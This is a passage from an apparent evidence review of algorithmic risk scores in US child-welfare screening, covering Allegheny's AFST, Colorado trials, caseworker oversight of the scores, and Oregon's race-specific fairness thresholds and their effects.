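Allegheny County introduced the AFST for all its screeners in August 2016, so researchers have had to compare earlier referrals with later ones. Two Stanford researchers hired by the county to evaluate the first version, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), compared about 31,000 children referred before the launch with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018 in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time.

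Decisions to investigate became more accurate, but part of the gain faded, and faded faster for Black children. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate, mainly for children aged four to six. The share of children the county investigated had been falling, but the decline stopped, especially for teenagers and Black children. Among 11 screeners with enough cases to compare, decisions were no more consistent than before, though the group was probably too small to show a change. These results are modest, and the county no longer uses this version of the tool.

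Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer period, from January 2010 to September 2019, and asked whether the tool changed the gap between Black and White families. Their main sample is 79,725 referrals that screeners had discretion over. They classify a referral as Black if it lists at least one Black child, and as White if it lists at least one White child and no Black child.

| Gap between Black and White referrals | Before the AFST | Change afterwards |
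|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Investigated, comparing referrals with the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Investigated, scores 18 to 20 only | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |
| A child removed within three months | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

For removals, the analysis also has a comparison group, the reports that the county must investigate whatever their score. Any general change in how the county treated Black families should affect these reports too. After adjusting for trends in that group, the gap in removals shrank by 1.7 percentage points, or 48 percent. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 3.5 points.

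The gap in removals between Black and White children narrowed mostly because removals of Black children fell, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues' estimates without controls. The share of discretionary referrals that led to a removal within three months fell by about 1.4 percentage points for Black children and rose by about 0.5 points for White children. They also see signs that the tool brought more high-risk White families into the investigated group.

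The overall gap in investigations narrowed sharply in the year the AFST was introduced, then partly widened again. But the reduction lasted among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, most of which go to investigation by default. The default protocol is therefore a likelier cause of the reduction than the score alone.

The estimates assume that nothing else changed the racial gap at about the same time. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the launch didn't coincide with any related change in procedure. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, however, describe several. County staff used to have to visit homes with a child under seven before deciding whether to investigate. At about the time the tool was fully in use, the county lowered that limit to under four. Black referrals include more young children, so this change alone could have affected the gap. It probably doesn't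 explain the large fall in the gap among the highest scores, because the rule concerned families who weren't already due for an investigation, but it could have contributed to the smaller overall change.

### Mistakes measured by later removals

A narrower gap would not be worth having if the agency missed more children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked for this by counting a decision as a false negative if screeners did not send an investigator and a child entered foster care within six months. They counted it as a false positive if screeners sent an investigator and no child entered care in that time. Their figures are shares of all discretionary referrals, unlike the false positive and false negative rates used elsewhere in this report.

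| Share of discretionary referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, then a removal | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, no removal | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, no allegation substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Both kinds of mistake became less common for both groups. Over the same years, false positives became more common among the mandatory abuse investigations, so a general trend doesn't explain the improvement.

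The test is partly circular, however. The AFST predicts removal, and its protocol calls for investigating the families of the children most likely to be removed. This leaves fewer such children in the families that aren't investigated, so the number of "missed" removals will tend to fall whether or not the removals protected anyone. An investigation can also cause a removal that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and the test counts that visit as justified. If the investigator instead arranges help and the child stays safely at home, the test counts the visit as a mistake. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that officials sometimes remove children wrongly, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens, so a comparison over time is still informative.

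The substantiation measure has a similar weakness, because the agency's own investigators decide whether the evidence supports an allegation. Their findings are more useful because they don't see the score. Hospital records are a better test than either measure, since diagnosing a broken arm doesn't depend on a caseworker's judgement. But they miss most neglect and include only children who saw a doctor.

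### Morning and afternoon meetings

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical fault in a large western county to study its risk score. After the county launched the score in December 2021, screening teams could see it in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones because of the fault. The full data cover about 130,000 records, one for each child on each referral, from October 2020 to September 2023.

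In the study, the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk families, and more likely to choose an informal assessment for some of the families they did visit. It had no clear effect on decisions about higher-risk families. The effects were small and faded over time, even as teams consulted the score more often. Teams may have already learned what they could from the score, or they may have kept consulting it without giving it much weight.

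The study is much weaker than its size suggests. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the change in morning decisions with the change in afternoon ones. But they report that unreliable time stamps kept them from identifying morning and afternoon meetings before the launch, so they could compare only meetings after it. Those morning and afternoon meetings differed in other ways. For example, afternoon teams handled more referrals from medical staff and more allegations of parental substance abuse.

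Some of the results also conflict. One passage attributes the overall effect to higher investigation rates for low-risk families, although the main conclusion is that those rates fell. In one analysis, children whose teams used the score were 3 points less likely to have another referral within two years, and in another they were 5 points more likely. Teams chose whether to open the score, so the families whose scores they opened may have differed from the start. The fading effect is worth testing elsewhere, but the study is weak evidence of whether the tool worked.

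Haim and Vaithianathan also summarise two studies of tools that agencies use after deciding to investigate. The first, of 121 counties, found no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments. Racial gaps narrowed, but agencies may have intervened more often in low-income families. The second, of several counties in one state, found that investigations of poorer families rose in some counties while gaps narrowed in others.

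### A number or a default

The Colorado teams saw a score and could decide how to use it, whereas Allegheny's screeners need a supervisor's approval to override the high-risk protocol. Agencies adopting a tool have to choose between these approaches, and the studies have conflicting findings.

The evidence for investigating high-scoring families by default comes mainly from Allegheny. The gap between Black and White families narrowed most, and for longest, where the default applied. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey found fewer injuries among children just above the threshold, so the additional investigations seem to have helped some children whom screeners might have passed over. Haim and Vaithianathan, who studied a county without a default, suggest that agencies could investigate high-scoring families unless the team gives reasons not to.

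To test the idea of investigating high-scoring children by default, Grimon and Mills looked at the children this would have added, those with a score of 20 whom teams had decided not to investigate. When teams could not see the score, these children went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a default would have reached children in real danger. When teams could see it, the figure was about 0.1, though this difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. Teams that saw the score but were free to ignore it had apparently already found most of the high-scoring children who needed a visit, so a default would mainly have added visits to the rest.

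The two sets of findings are compatible because the agencies work differently. In Colorado, about five social workers discuss each family and can question a high score or notice what it leaves out. In Allegheny, a screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor reviews it. A default probably helps more where fewer people consider each case, but nobody has tested this by randomly assigning families to a score or a default within the same agency.

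Even the colour of the score on the screen may slightly influence decisions. In the western county, the score changed from orange to red at a fixed probability. Cases just on the red side were more likely to be investigated, and more likely to be formally investigated, than almost identical cases on the orange side. Most of the other colour changes made no difference, so with several comparisons this result may be due to chance.

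### Who did the research, and the claim about deaths

The people who built these tools took part in much of the research on them. Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein co-wrote the Allegheny study of racial gaps, and Vaithianathan also co-wrote the morning-and-afternoon study. The two built the AFST under contract to the county and disclose interests in a company that sells data analytics consulting. Grimon and Mills did not build the Colorado tool, but its developers supplied the scores and the random assignments, and the trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead.

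Those connections don't make the findings wrong. Developers can use data that outsiders rarely get, and Grimon and Mills registered their trial in advance and published corrections that weakened their results. But developers choose which agencies to study and which outcomes to measure, so a large trial by people with no stake in the tools would be stronger evidence. Other researchers can ask Allegheny County for the data behind the study of racial gaps, although its authors can't publish them.

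FREOPP, which supports the AFST, writes that its introduction in Allegheny County "has been associated with" 23 percent fewer child deaths and near-deaths and about 20 percent fewer repeat referrals. This association doesn't show that the tool caused the reductions, because other things also changed in the county, including the launch of Hello Baby.

Deaths and near-deaths are also likely to be few. In a county with 20 in a typical year, chance alone would commonly move the total by four or five, or 20 to 25 percent. Grimon and Mills had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15 percent change in removals, and removals affected 2 percent of the children in their trial. Deaths are far rarer, so a trial to test the claim would have to combine many counties over several years.

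## Do caseworkers catch the scores' mistakes?

Agencies respond to many worries about risk scores by pointing out that a person makes the decision. The leaders of Allegheny County's child welfare office say they never let the AFST decide on its own (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). Having a person decide protects families only if workers can tell when a score is wrong and feel free to depart from it.

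A screener may recognize that a score is too high after learning from a phone call that the father whose record raised it is in jail and has no contact with the child. But when a family with a low score later harms a child, the score may still have been a fair estimate of an unlikely event, with no mistake for the screener to notice.

People can follow a machine's recommendation even when available information shows that it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, like a pilot who stops watching the instruments in a highly automated cockpit. In an error of commission, the person acts on a false alarm, like a doctor who orders an invasive test because the software suggested it. People can also ignore a useful tool after seeing it make a mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

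### When the software showed the wrong score

From August 2016 to the end of 2017, database queries in the AFST's first version sometimes returned zeros by mistake, so some scores left out parts of a family's history. The county later disclosed the fault and recalculated the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the original and recalculated scores to study how screeners treated the wrong ones.

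Screeners followed incorrect scores less often than correct ones. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent investigators to almost 60 percent of the families whose score should have been higher, and to about 30 percent of the others. They seem to have been right to treat the two groups differently, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and only 15 percent of those they visited in the second. Screeners sent investigators to 66 percent of all referrals with a "mandatory" flag, but to 57 percent of those the software flagged by mistake.

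Two years later, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) did a stricter analysis that controlled for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The fault was common in their data, where the displayed score matched the recalculated one in only 22 percent of 10,946 referrals. It was too low in 53 percent, though most of the errors were small. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have had a mandatory flag, 1,958 appeared without one.

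Screeners dealt well with scores that were too low. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for these referrals as for error-free referrals with the same recalculated score. Wrong flags were rarer but more troubling. Only 41 referrals had one. Their odds of being investigated were about 2.4 times as high as those of similar referrals without a flag, and the investigations seem to have led to services less often. With so few cases, neither result met the researchers' standard of significance, but both suggest some automation bias where overruling the software required a supervisor's approval.

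The study doesn't show that screeners noticed the fault. The fault mostly affected families with existing records, which screeners could still read. Even before the tool existed, investigation rates closely tracked the scores that families would have received. Screeners may have judged cases from the file and the phone call and given the score little weight.

### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

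To see what workers do with a score, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 recorded screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (*Sociological Science*, January 2026). The meetings covered 207 referrals, at an average of about 12 minutes each. The county had recently introduced a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home, and in their trial there, Fitzpatrick and colleagues gave some teams access to it. Those teams were supposed to discuss the family first, then open the score and take it into account.

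When the score agreed with the team's view, workers noted the match and moved on, and the researchers found no case in which anyone questioned it. Workers ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one described a 12 as "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed how often children with each score were later removed, from under 5 percent for scores below 9 to 35 percent for a score of 20, but the workers discussed only the score.

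Very high and very low scores got more attention. When one of them conflicted with the team's judgment, workers usually blamed the tool, saying it relied too much on old records, gave too much weight to factors such as a parent's drinking, or had too little information about the family. One team declined to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the earlier concerns.

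Some of these explanations were sound. For example, the score couldn't reflect a fresh injury because it used nothing from the current report. Others were guesses, such as when workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, though this tool didn't use criminal records.

A high score changed only two decisions. In one, a team had planned to screen out an ambiguous report of physical abuse but reconsidered because of a score of 16. In the other, a team had planned to take no action on an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that referral. The researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions.

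The transcripts can't show whether the team or the score was right when the two differed. They come from one county soon after it began using the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them. The transcripts do reveal a weakness in this kind of oversight. The workers examined a score only when it differed from their own judgment, so they would miss a wrong score that matched a wrong first impression.

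### What if the score had decided alone?

Cheng and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the AFST had made every discretionary screening decision in Allegheny County between 2016 and 2018, assuming that a score of 15 or more would always lead to an investigation. The county then told them that it used different data for its own analysis and that the researchers' data sometimes had one child confused with another. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with the county's corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. Fogliato and colleagues similarly compared referrals that included a Black child with all others.

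| Share investigated, Black v white (or other) | Score alone | Workers with the score | Workers before the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 71% v 51% | 62% v 53% | 53% v 41% |
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected data | 68% v 50% | 50% v 43% | 51% v 43% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 66% v 51% | 62% v 53% | 68% v 59% |

On the corrected data, the tool alone would have sent investigators to about two thirds of Black children and half of white children, a gap of 18 percentage points. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 7 points.

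That comparison makes the workers look somewhat better than it should. On the corrected figures, following the tool alone would have meant investigating about 59 percent of Black and white children together, while the workers investigated about 47 percent. Some of the difference in the gaps may therefore come from the larger number of investigations. When Fogliato and colleagues held that number constant, the gap they measured still fell from 15 points to 9.

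The gap in the workers' own decisions was also about as wide before the tool arrived, so in these years they mostly kept the score from widening it. But Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer period and found that the gap narrowed after the launch.

The county replies that it designed the tool to support human decisions and never meant it to act alone. That fairly answers anyone who reads the first column as a record of what happened to families. But critics such as Virginia Eubanks worry that an agency short of money might one day let a tool like this decide. If people are keeping the racial gap from widening, the county also has to preserve the conditions that let them disagree with the tool.

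A smaller gap doesn't mean fewer mistakes. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child was removed within two years or reported again within two months. On that measure, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4 percent and the workers for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

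### Why workers overrule a score, and why they may not

In July 2021, the same research group interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County and watched most of them work. In one case, the score was 20, but the screener wanted to leave the family alone because the child was already in custody and a visit would have achieved nothing. In another case, a mother of four had a score of 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, a recent truancy case and serious dental problems.

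*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how screeners considered callers' motives, for example when parents in a dispute kept reporting each other. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by the research group GroupLens, describes a worker who considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant.

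Six of the nine screeners and three of the four supervisors thought the tool overrated families with long public records and underrated families with short ones. Black families in the county tend to have longer records, so workers who corrected for this would have narrowed the racial gap without trying to. One supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". Five screeners did think about race, because they believed people report Black families too readily.

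Nobody checked whether these overrides were right, and some of the beliefs behind them were mistaken. One screener said that the AFST ignored the current allegation, although the version in use did include it in broad categories. The county publishes documents about the model but tells screeners little about it, fearing that they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. So the screeners taught themselves, by rerunning the tool with altered details and betting on what a score would be.

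The county's fear has some basis, since Moon and colleagues cite earlier research in which caseworkers changed a tool's inputs because they thought its results were wrong. This may give one family a fairer score, but the false entry stays in the record and can distort later scores. Secrecy also causes a problem, because a screener who doesn't know what a score includes can't tell whether a worrying fact is already part of it.

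Fear of blame can make workers follow a score they doubt. If a screener dismisses a score of 20 and the child is then hurt, the file will show the high score. A needless investigation rarely attracts the same attention. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score". Eiermann and colleagues report that, in the wider trial, workers who saw the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, possibly because they feared missing a child in danger. In Allegheny, Kawakami and colleagues found that pressure from the organisation affected how much workers relied on the tool, whatever they thought of it.

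### When the human check is real

The Allegheny and Colorado studies did not vary the conditions under which workers review scores, so the evidence on which conditions matter at a hotline is indirect. Experiments in other fields, which varied some of these conditions, suggest that workers need information of their own, enough time, a clear idea of what the score leaves out, and colleagues to discuss the case with.

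During the AFST fault, the screeners had the phone call and the correct records, and many had learned the job without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions before the tool existed. This might be an improvement if the score is better than a novice's judgement, but it also means fewer workers check the score independently. By 2021, four of the nine Allegheny screeners interviewed had never done the job without the AFST.

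The Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills gives the best evidence that knowing what a score leaves out can help. The workers knew that their score came from past child welfare records. Grimon and Mills analysed notes from team meetings and found that teams with the score seemed to pay more attention to things it didn't capture, such as who was in the family and what had changed since the last report. The benefits were concentrated in complicated referrals, including those where the team had expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history.

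Team discussion may also have helped, since in that trial the score reduced group differences more when the team was larger. In Allegheny, screeners and supervisors sit close together and often ask colleagues about difficult cases.

Research in other fields has found that people rely more on automated advice when they are rushed or the task is complex. An agency that uses a score to justify larger caseloads would therefore make its caseworkers less likely to catch the score's mistakes.

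When workers see the score may also matter. Workers who form a view before seeing it are less likely to be led by it, but the Douglas County transcripts suggest that they may also dismiss a useful warning. Tests in other settings that asked people to make their own decision first have had mixed results.

Human oversight exists in name only when reviewers see little beyond what the model used, have a minute or two for each case, and must give reasons for disagreeing with the score but not for agreeing with it. This can happen at a child protection hotline or when immigration officers review files that software has already sorted.

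To tell whether its staff are really checking the scores, an agency would have to follow up a sample of cases in which they overrode the score and a sample in which they agreed with it. The override rate isn't enough, because staff can be wrong to override a score and right to agree with it. The cases of agreement need particular attention, since in Douglas County nobody questioned those scores.

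## Do fairness corrections make the scores safer to use?

Caseworkers can catch a score's mistakes only one family at a time, but developers can change the tool so that its mistakes fall more evenly on different groups, as Oregon did from the start. A correction makes a tool safer if fewer families go through needless investigations and separations, or fewer children come to harm because nobody intervened. Equal error rates don't guarantee either result. A coin toss has the same error rates for every group, but it is useless because it wrongly flags half of the blameless families and misses half of the children in danger.

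### Before, during and after training

A correction before training changes the records that the model learns from. Suppose officials removed 20 of 100 Black children and 10 of 100 white children. Developers can count each removed Black child as 0.75 of a child and each removed white child as 1.5, and adjust the remaining children to match, so that both groups have a weighted removal rate of 15 percent. The model is then less likely to rely on facts that merely stand in for race. The altered records are closer to the truth if officials removed Black children too readily, but they hide some of the danger if the Black children were at greater risk.

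A correction during training adds a penalty, much as the LASSO charges for weights. The software minimises

prediction error + μ × (the gap in error rates between groups)

where a higher μ produces more equal errors and usually a less accurate model. The penalty affects every weight at once, so developers can't easily show a caseworker what it changed.

A correction applied after training changes how the model's estimates become scores or flags, without changing the model. Developers usually set a separate threshold for each group. Because that one threshold determines both the group's false positive rate and its false negative rate, they can usually match one rate across groups but match the other only approximately. Some methods match both by randomly changing a few flags.

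Oregon chose separate thresholds. Purdy and Glass (2020), who worked for the state's Department of Human Services, write in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* that they wanted a method they could explain to staff, measure, and reuse with any model. They ruled out random switching because the people they consulted would not accept a child's score depending on chance. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) also note in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* that an agency can correct a commercial product this way without access to its inner workings.

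Most objections to fairness corrections are that they make scores less accurate. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found that the loss was small in the public policy problems they studied. Oregon's figures also show a small overall loss, but the changes for some families were larger.

### Oregon's thresholds

Oregon introduced its Safety at Screening Tool in December 2018 and modelled it on the AFST but used only child welfare records. It gave each child two scores from 1 to 4. One estimated the chance of removal within two years if the agency investigated, and the other the chance of a later investigation if it didn't. Scores of 3 and 4 meant an above-average risk. Screeners saw the scores after entering the report and could decide as they wished.

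Oregon's list of inputs includes the child's race, which the AFST leaves out. The state's Department of Human Services defended this in a 2019 report, arguing that other records can stand in for race anyway. The department defined fairness as error rate balance and looked for thresholds for each group that improved that balance while staying close to the original ones.

To measure balance, the department calculated the false positive and false negative rates of four groups. For each rate, it compared every pair of groups by dividing the smaller figure by the larger. The lowest of the 12 ratios is the balance score, so 1 means the groups have identical error rates. The correction raised the score from 0.43 to 0.76, while accuracy fell from 81 to 79 percent.

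| Group | False positive rate, before | After | False negative rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 21% | 36% | 29% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 21% | 29% | 27% |
| Native American | 34% | 27% | 24% | 30% |
| White, probably with Asian | 16% | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| All children | 17% | 21% | 33% | 29% |

Oregon DHS labels the groups BL, HS, NV and WA but does not define these codes. Purdy and Glass use BL for Black children and NV for children who are Native American or eligible under the Indian Child Welfare Act, a federal law on removing Native children from their families. HS is almost certainly Hispanic. WA may combine white and Asian children, since Purdy and Glass merged small groups with others that had similar outcomes.

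The department doesn't state the threshold behind these error rates either, but it can be worked out from the other published figures. About 7 percent of the children were later removed from home. With the error rates in the table, the tool would flag about 21 percent of children before the correction and 24 percent after it. The same shares of children scored 3 or 4 for removal, so the threshold must lie between scores 2 and 3. The same calculation gives accuracy of about 82 percent before the correction and 78 percent after it, close to the published 81 and 79 percent.

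### Who gained and who lost

The correction helped Native American families most when their children were not later removed. Of every 100 such children, the tool wrongly flagged 27, down from 34. But of every 100 Native American children whom officials later removed, it failed to flag 30, up from 24.

The reverse happened to Black children. They had the lowest false positive rate of any group before the correction, so balancing the rates raised theirs by two fifths. But the tool also missed fewer of the Black children who were later removed. Critics of the AFST mostly worried about needless investigations of Black families, and on that measure Oregon's correction made things worse.

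The gap between Black and Native American false positive rates shrank by 13 percentage points. Seven of those points came from fewer wrong flags for Native American children and six from more wrong flags for Black children. Both kinds of change improve the balance score equally, but only the first prevents any investigations.

Across all groups, the correction mainly made the tool flag more children. The published rates imply the following:

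| Per 1,000 children | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, later removed | 47 | 50 |
| Flagged, not removed | 158 | 195 |
| Missed, later removed | 23 | 20 |

With the correction, the tool caught about three more removals and wrongly flagged about 37 more children. The extra flags were right about 7 percent of the time, the same rate as flagging children at random, because children near the threshold have roughly average risk. Lowering the threshold for everybody would also have reduced missed cases, so the fall in the false negative rate from 33 to 29 percent doesn't show that the correction improved the predictions.

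The fall in accuracy is also a poor guide to harm, since a tool that flagged nobody would be right for 93 percent of these children. The harm depends on how screeners respond to a score of 3. If they ignore it, 37 extra wrong flags do families no harm. If they investigate because of it, many more families get a visit for each additional child found.

Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief* described the result more generously, saying that the correction improved predictions for each racial group. That can't be true of accuracy, because overall accuracy fell. The error rates also treat a removal as the correct outcome. If officials removed Native American children too readily, some of the 30 percent whom the corrected tool missed should have stayed at home.

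### Deciding when children go home

Oregon's second tool, built by Purdy and Glass, estimated the chance that a foster child sent home to their parents would be back in care within a year. About 17 percent of these returns fail. Only 36 percent of children who had been in care for 90 days went home within the following year. The state hoped to send more children home and to give extra help to families whose reunion looked at risk of failing.

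The model had an AUC of 0.73, and its output was again a score from 1 to 4. Purdy and Glass chose each group's thresholds by minimising

(1 − *w*) × (1 − ERB) + *w* × (share of scores changed)

where ERB is the balance score and *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the developers care about leaving scores alone. Suppose new thresholds would raise ERB from 0.6 to 0.8 and change 5 percent of scores. With *w* at 0.2, the old thresholds cost 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the new ones cost 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17, so the software adopts the new ones. With *w* at 0.9, the old ones cost 0.04 and the new ones 0.065, so it keeps the old.

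They tried 101 values of *w*, each on 200 random samples that included every child only once, averaged the results, and picked the values that gave the best balance. At the high-risk threshold, which separates a 3 from a 4, the best value was zero, so the formula there gave no weight to keeping scores unchanged. Balance at that threshold rose from 0.59 to 0.87. Across all three thresholds, 4.76 percent of scores changed.

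| Group | High-risk threshold, before | After | Safe returns wrongly rated high-risk, before | After | Failed returns missed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 34.9% | 38.7% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 70.6% | 75.5% |
| Hispanic, Pacific Islander or Asian | 34.9% | 31.3% | 3.4% | 4.7% | 75.6% | 69.0% |
| Native American | 34.9% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 4.6% | 66.9% | 68.3% |
| White | 34.9% | 35.2% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 76.9% | 77.1% |

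Here the correction made Black children less likely to receive the worst score, the opposite of its effect in the screening tool. A wrong high-risk rating could keep a child in foster care for extra months, so the correction slightly helped Black and Native American families whose reunions would have lasted. It slightly hurt Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Asian families. Among Black children whose return home failed, the corrected tool did not flag about five more in every 100 as high-risk, and those families might have missed out on help.

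These changes are small compared with the tool's general weakness at this threshold, where it missed three quarters of failed returns both before and after the correction. At lower thresholds, it caught more of them but wrongly flagged many more safe returns.

Purdy and Glass chose the thresholds and measured the improvement on the same records, and they acknowledge that the results may be too favourable. They didn't set aside test data because some groups were small, with Black children making up only about 5 percent of the records. This was less of a problem for the model's predictions, since each child's estimate came from models that hadn't seen that child. Purdy and Glass also doubted that the problem mattered much, because they had every past reunification in the state rather than a sample. But the thresholds were meant for future children, so a test on later years would have been useful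 even if it was imprecise.

The correction also made the scores less well calibrated, which was unavoidable because the fairness measures conflict. Purdy and Glass warn that workers might respond by taking a child's race into account when they read a score, and they would rely on training to prevent this. Before choosing error rate balance, they consulted many people, including caseworkers, lawyers, foster parents and young people who had been in care. They don't list parents whose children the state had removed.

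### How Oregon's tools ended

In May 2022 the department emailed staff that hotline workers would stop using the screening tool at the end of June. The email cited "extensive analysis" and a wish to reduce disparities in who gets investigated, according to the Associated Press article *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022). Weeks earlier, AP had reported on racial disparities in the AFST's recommendations. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon who had questioned the department about racial bias, welcomed the decision.

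The department's spokesman, Jake Sunderland, gave a different reason for dropping the tool. According to Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse* (2022), he denied that racially biased results or press coverage had influenced the decision, and pointed out that the tool had a fairness correction. He said the score could not be built into Structured Decision Making, the points checklist the state was adopting, because the checklist uses information specific to each family. That explains why the two tools couldn't be merged, but not why screeners couldn't look at both. Sunderland declined to tell AP about any disparities that had influenced the change.

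Sunderland said the department had paused its pilot of the reunification tool months earlier because of inadequate data and didn't expect to restart it soon. He didn't say what was wrong with the data, so the pause is not evidence for or against the correction.

Oregon doesn't appear to have published any measurement of the correction's effect on families. In 2019 Oregon DHS listed results it expected by that December, including a smaller racial disparity in foster care placements and fewer investigations of low-risk reports. It warned that the effect of any single change might be hard to isolate. The state had just merged its local hotlines into one and hired about 70 percent of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare, so any improvement in those months could have come from the merger, the new staff, the score or the correction.

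### Errors compared with what would have happened anyway

A deeper problem with Oregon's error rates is that an investigation can change the outcome used to judge the flag. Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 children would end up in foster care if nobody helped. The agency helps 60 of them in group A and 20 in group B, and the help always works. A tool that flagged all 200 children would seem to have made 60 errors in group A and 20 in group B. A developer who then raised group A's threshold to balance the errors would remove flags from children whom help was keeping out of care.

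Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose measuring errors against what would have happened without the intervention. A counterfactual false positive is a flagged child who would have been fine if nobody had investigated. They show that equalizing ordinary error rates across groups also equalizes the counterfactual rates only under conditions that rarely hold, and that an existing correction method can widen the counterfactual gap.

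Nobody can see what would have happened to an investigated family without the investigation, so researchers estimate it in two steps. They train a model on uninvestigated families and use it to predict the outcome for every family. They then adjust for the model's errors on the uninvestigated families, giving more weight to those that resemble the investigated ones. If a family had a one in four chance of going uninvestigated, its error counts four times. Researchers call the method "doubly robust" because the estimate is sound if either the outcome model or the estimated chance of investigation is right.

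They tested this on more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's hotline, using a new referral within six months as the outcome. One model was trained on all the calls and the other only on calls that nobody investigated. The ordinary test favoured the first model, and the counterfactual test favoured the second. Foster care placements, which neither model was trained to predict, supported the counterfactual result. If each model chose half of the calls for investigation, as screeners did, the first would miss nearly half of those that led to a placement, and the second would miss 27 percent.

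The ordinary test also made the second model look badly calibrated by race. Coston and colleagues attribute this to the county intervening more often in Black families' cases, which lowered the risk recorded for them. On the counterfactual test, the model was well calibrated for both Black and white families. A developer who trusted the ordinary test could have made the sounder model worse by trying to correct it.

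Mishler and colleagues give an example of a correction that harms the group it is supposed to protect. A school uses a score to assign tutors. Before the score, 60 percent of the minority students who needed a tutor got one, compared with 40 percent of the majority students. The developers then equalize the score's ordinary error rates at 10 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives in both groups. If tutoring rescues 80 percent of the students who need it, these figures imply that the score identifies about 46 percent of minority students in need and 58 percent of majority students in need. A school that followed the score would leave more minority students without the help they need than before, because their past success with tutors makes them look low-risk.

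Investigations may work the same way, although the evidence that they help children is limited. Counterfactual measures are therefore a better test of safety than Oregon's. But like any model trained only on uninvestigated families, they assume that the records leave out nothing important. That assumption is more plausible in Allegheny than in most agencies, because its data contained over 1,000 facts per call, including workers' ratings of danger. A new referral is also an imperfect sign of harm, since it depends on who decides to call.

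Even a score with equal counterfactual error rates across groups doesn't ensure equal treatment. Mishler and colleagues point out that workers have wide freedom in interpreting a score, and may combine it with other information in ways that treat the groups differently.

### Different thresholds for the same risk

Under Oregon's reunification thresholds, a white child with a 36 percent chance of a failed return would score 4 and a Black child with the same chance would score 3. At 32 percent, a Hispanic child would score 4 and a white child 3. Many people would call that discrimination, whatever its purpose. Lawyers call it disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of their race. Disparate impact occurs when a rule ignores race but burdens one group more without sufficient reason.

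The US Constitution allows a government to classify people by race only for a compelling purpose and only as far as that purpose requires. The Supreme Court applied this test in 2023 when it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Since 1991, federal law has also forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores for different races on job tests. That law doesn't cover child protection, but Oregon did almost exactly what it forbids employers to do.

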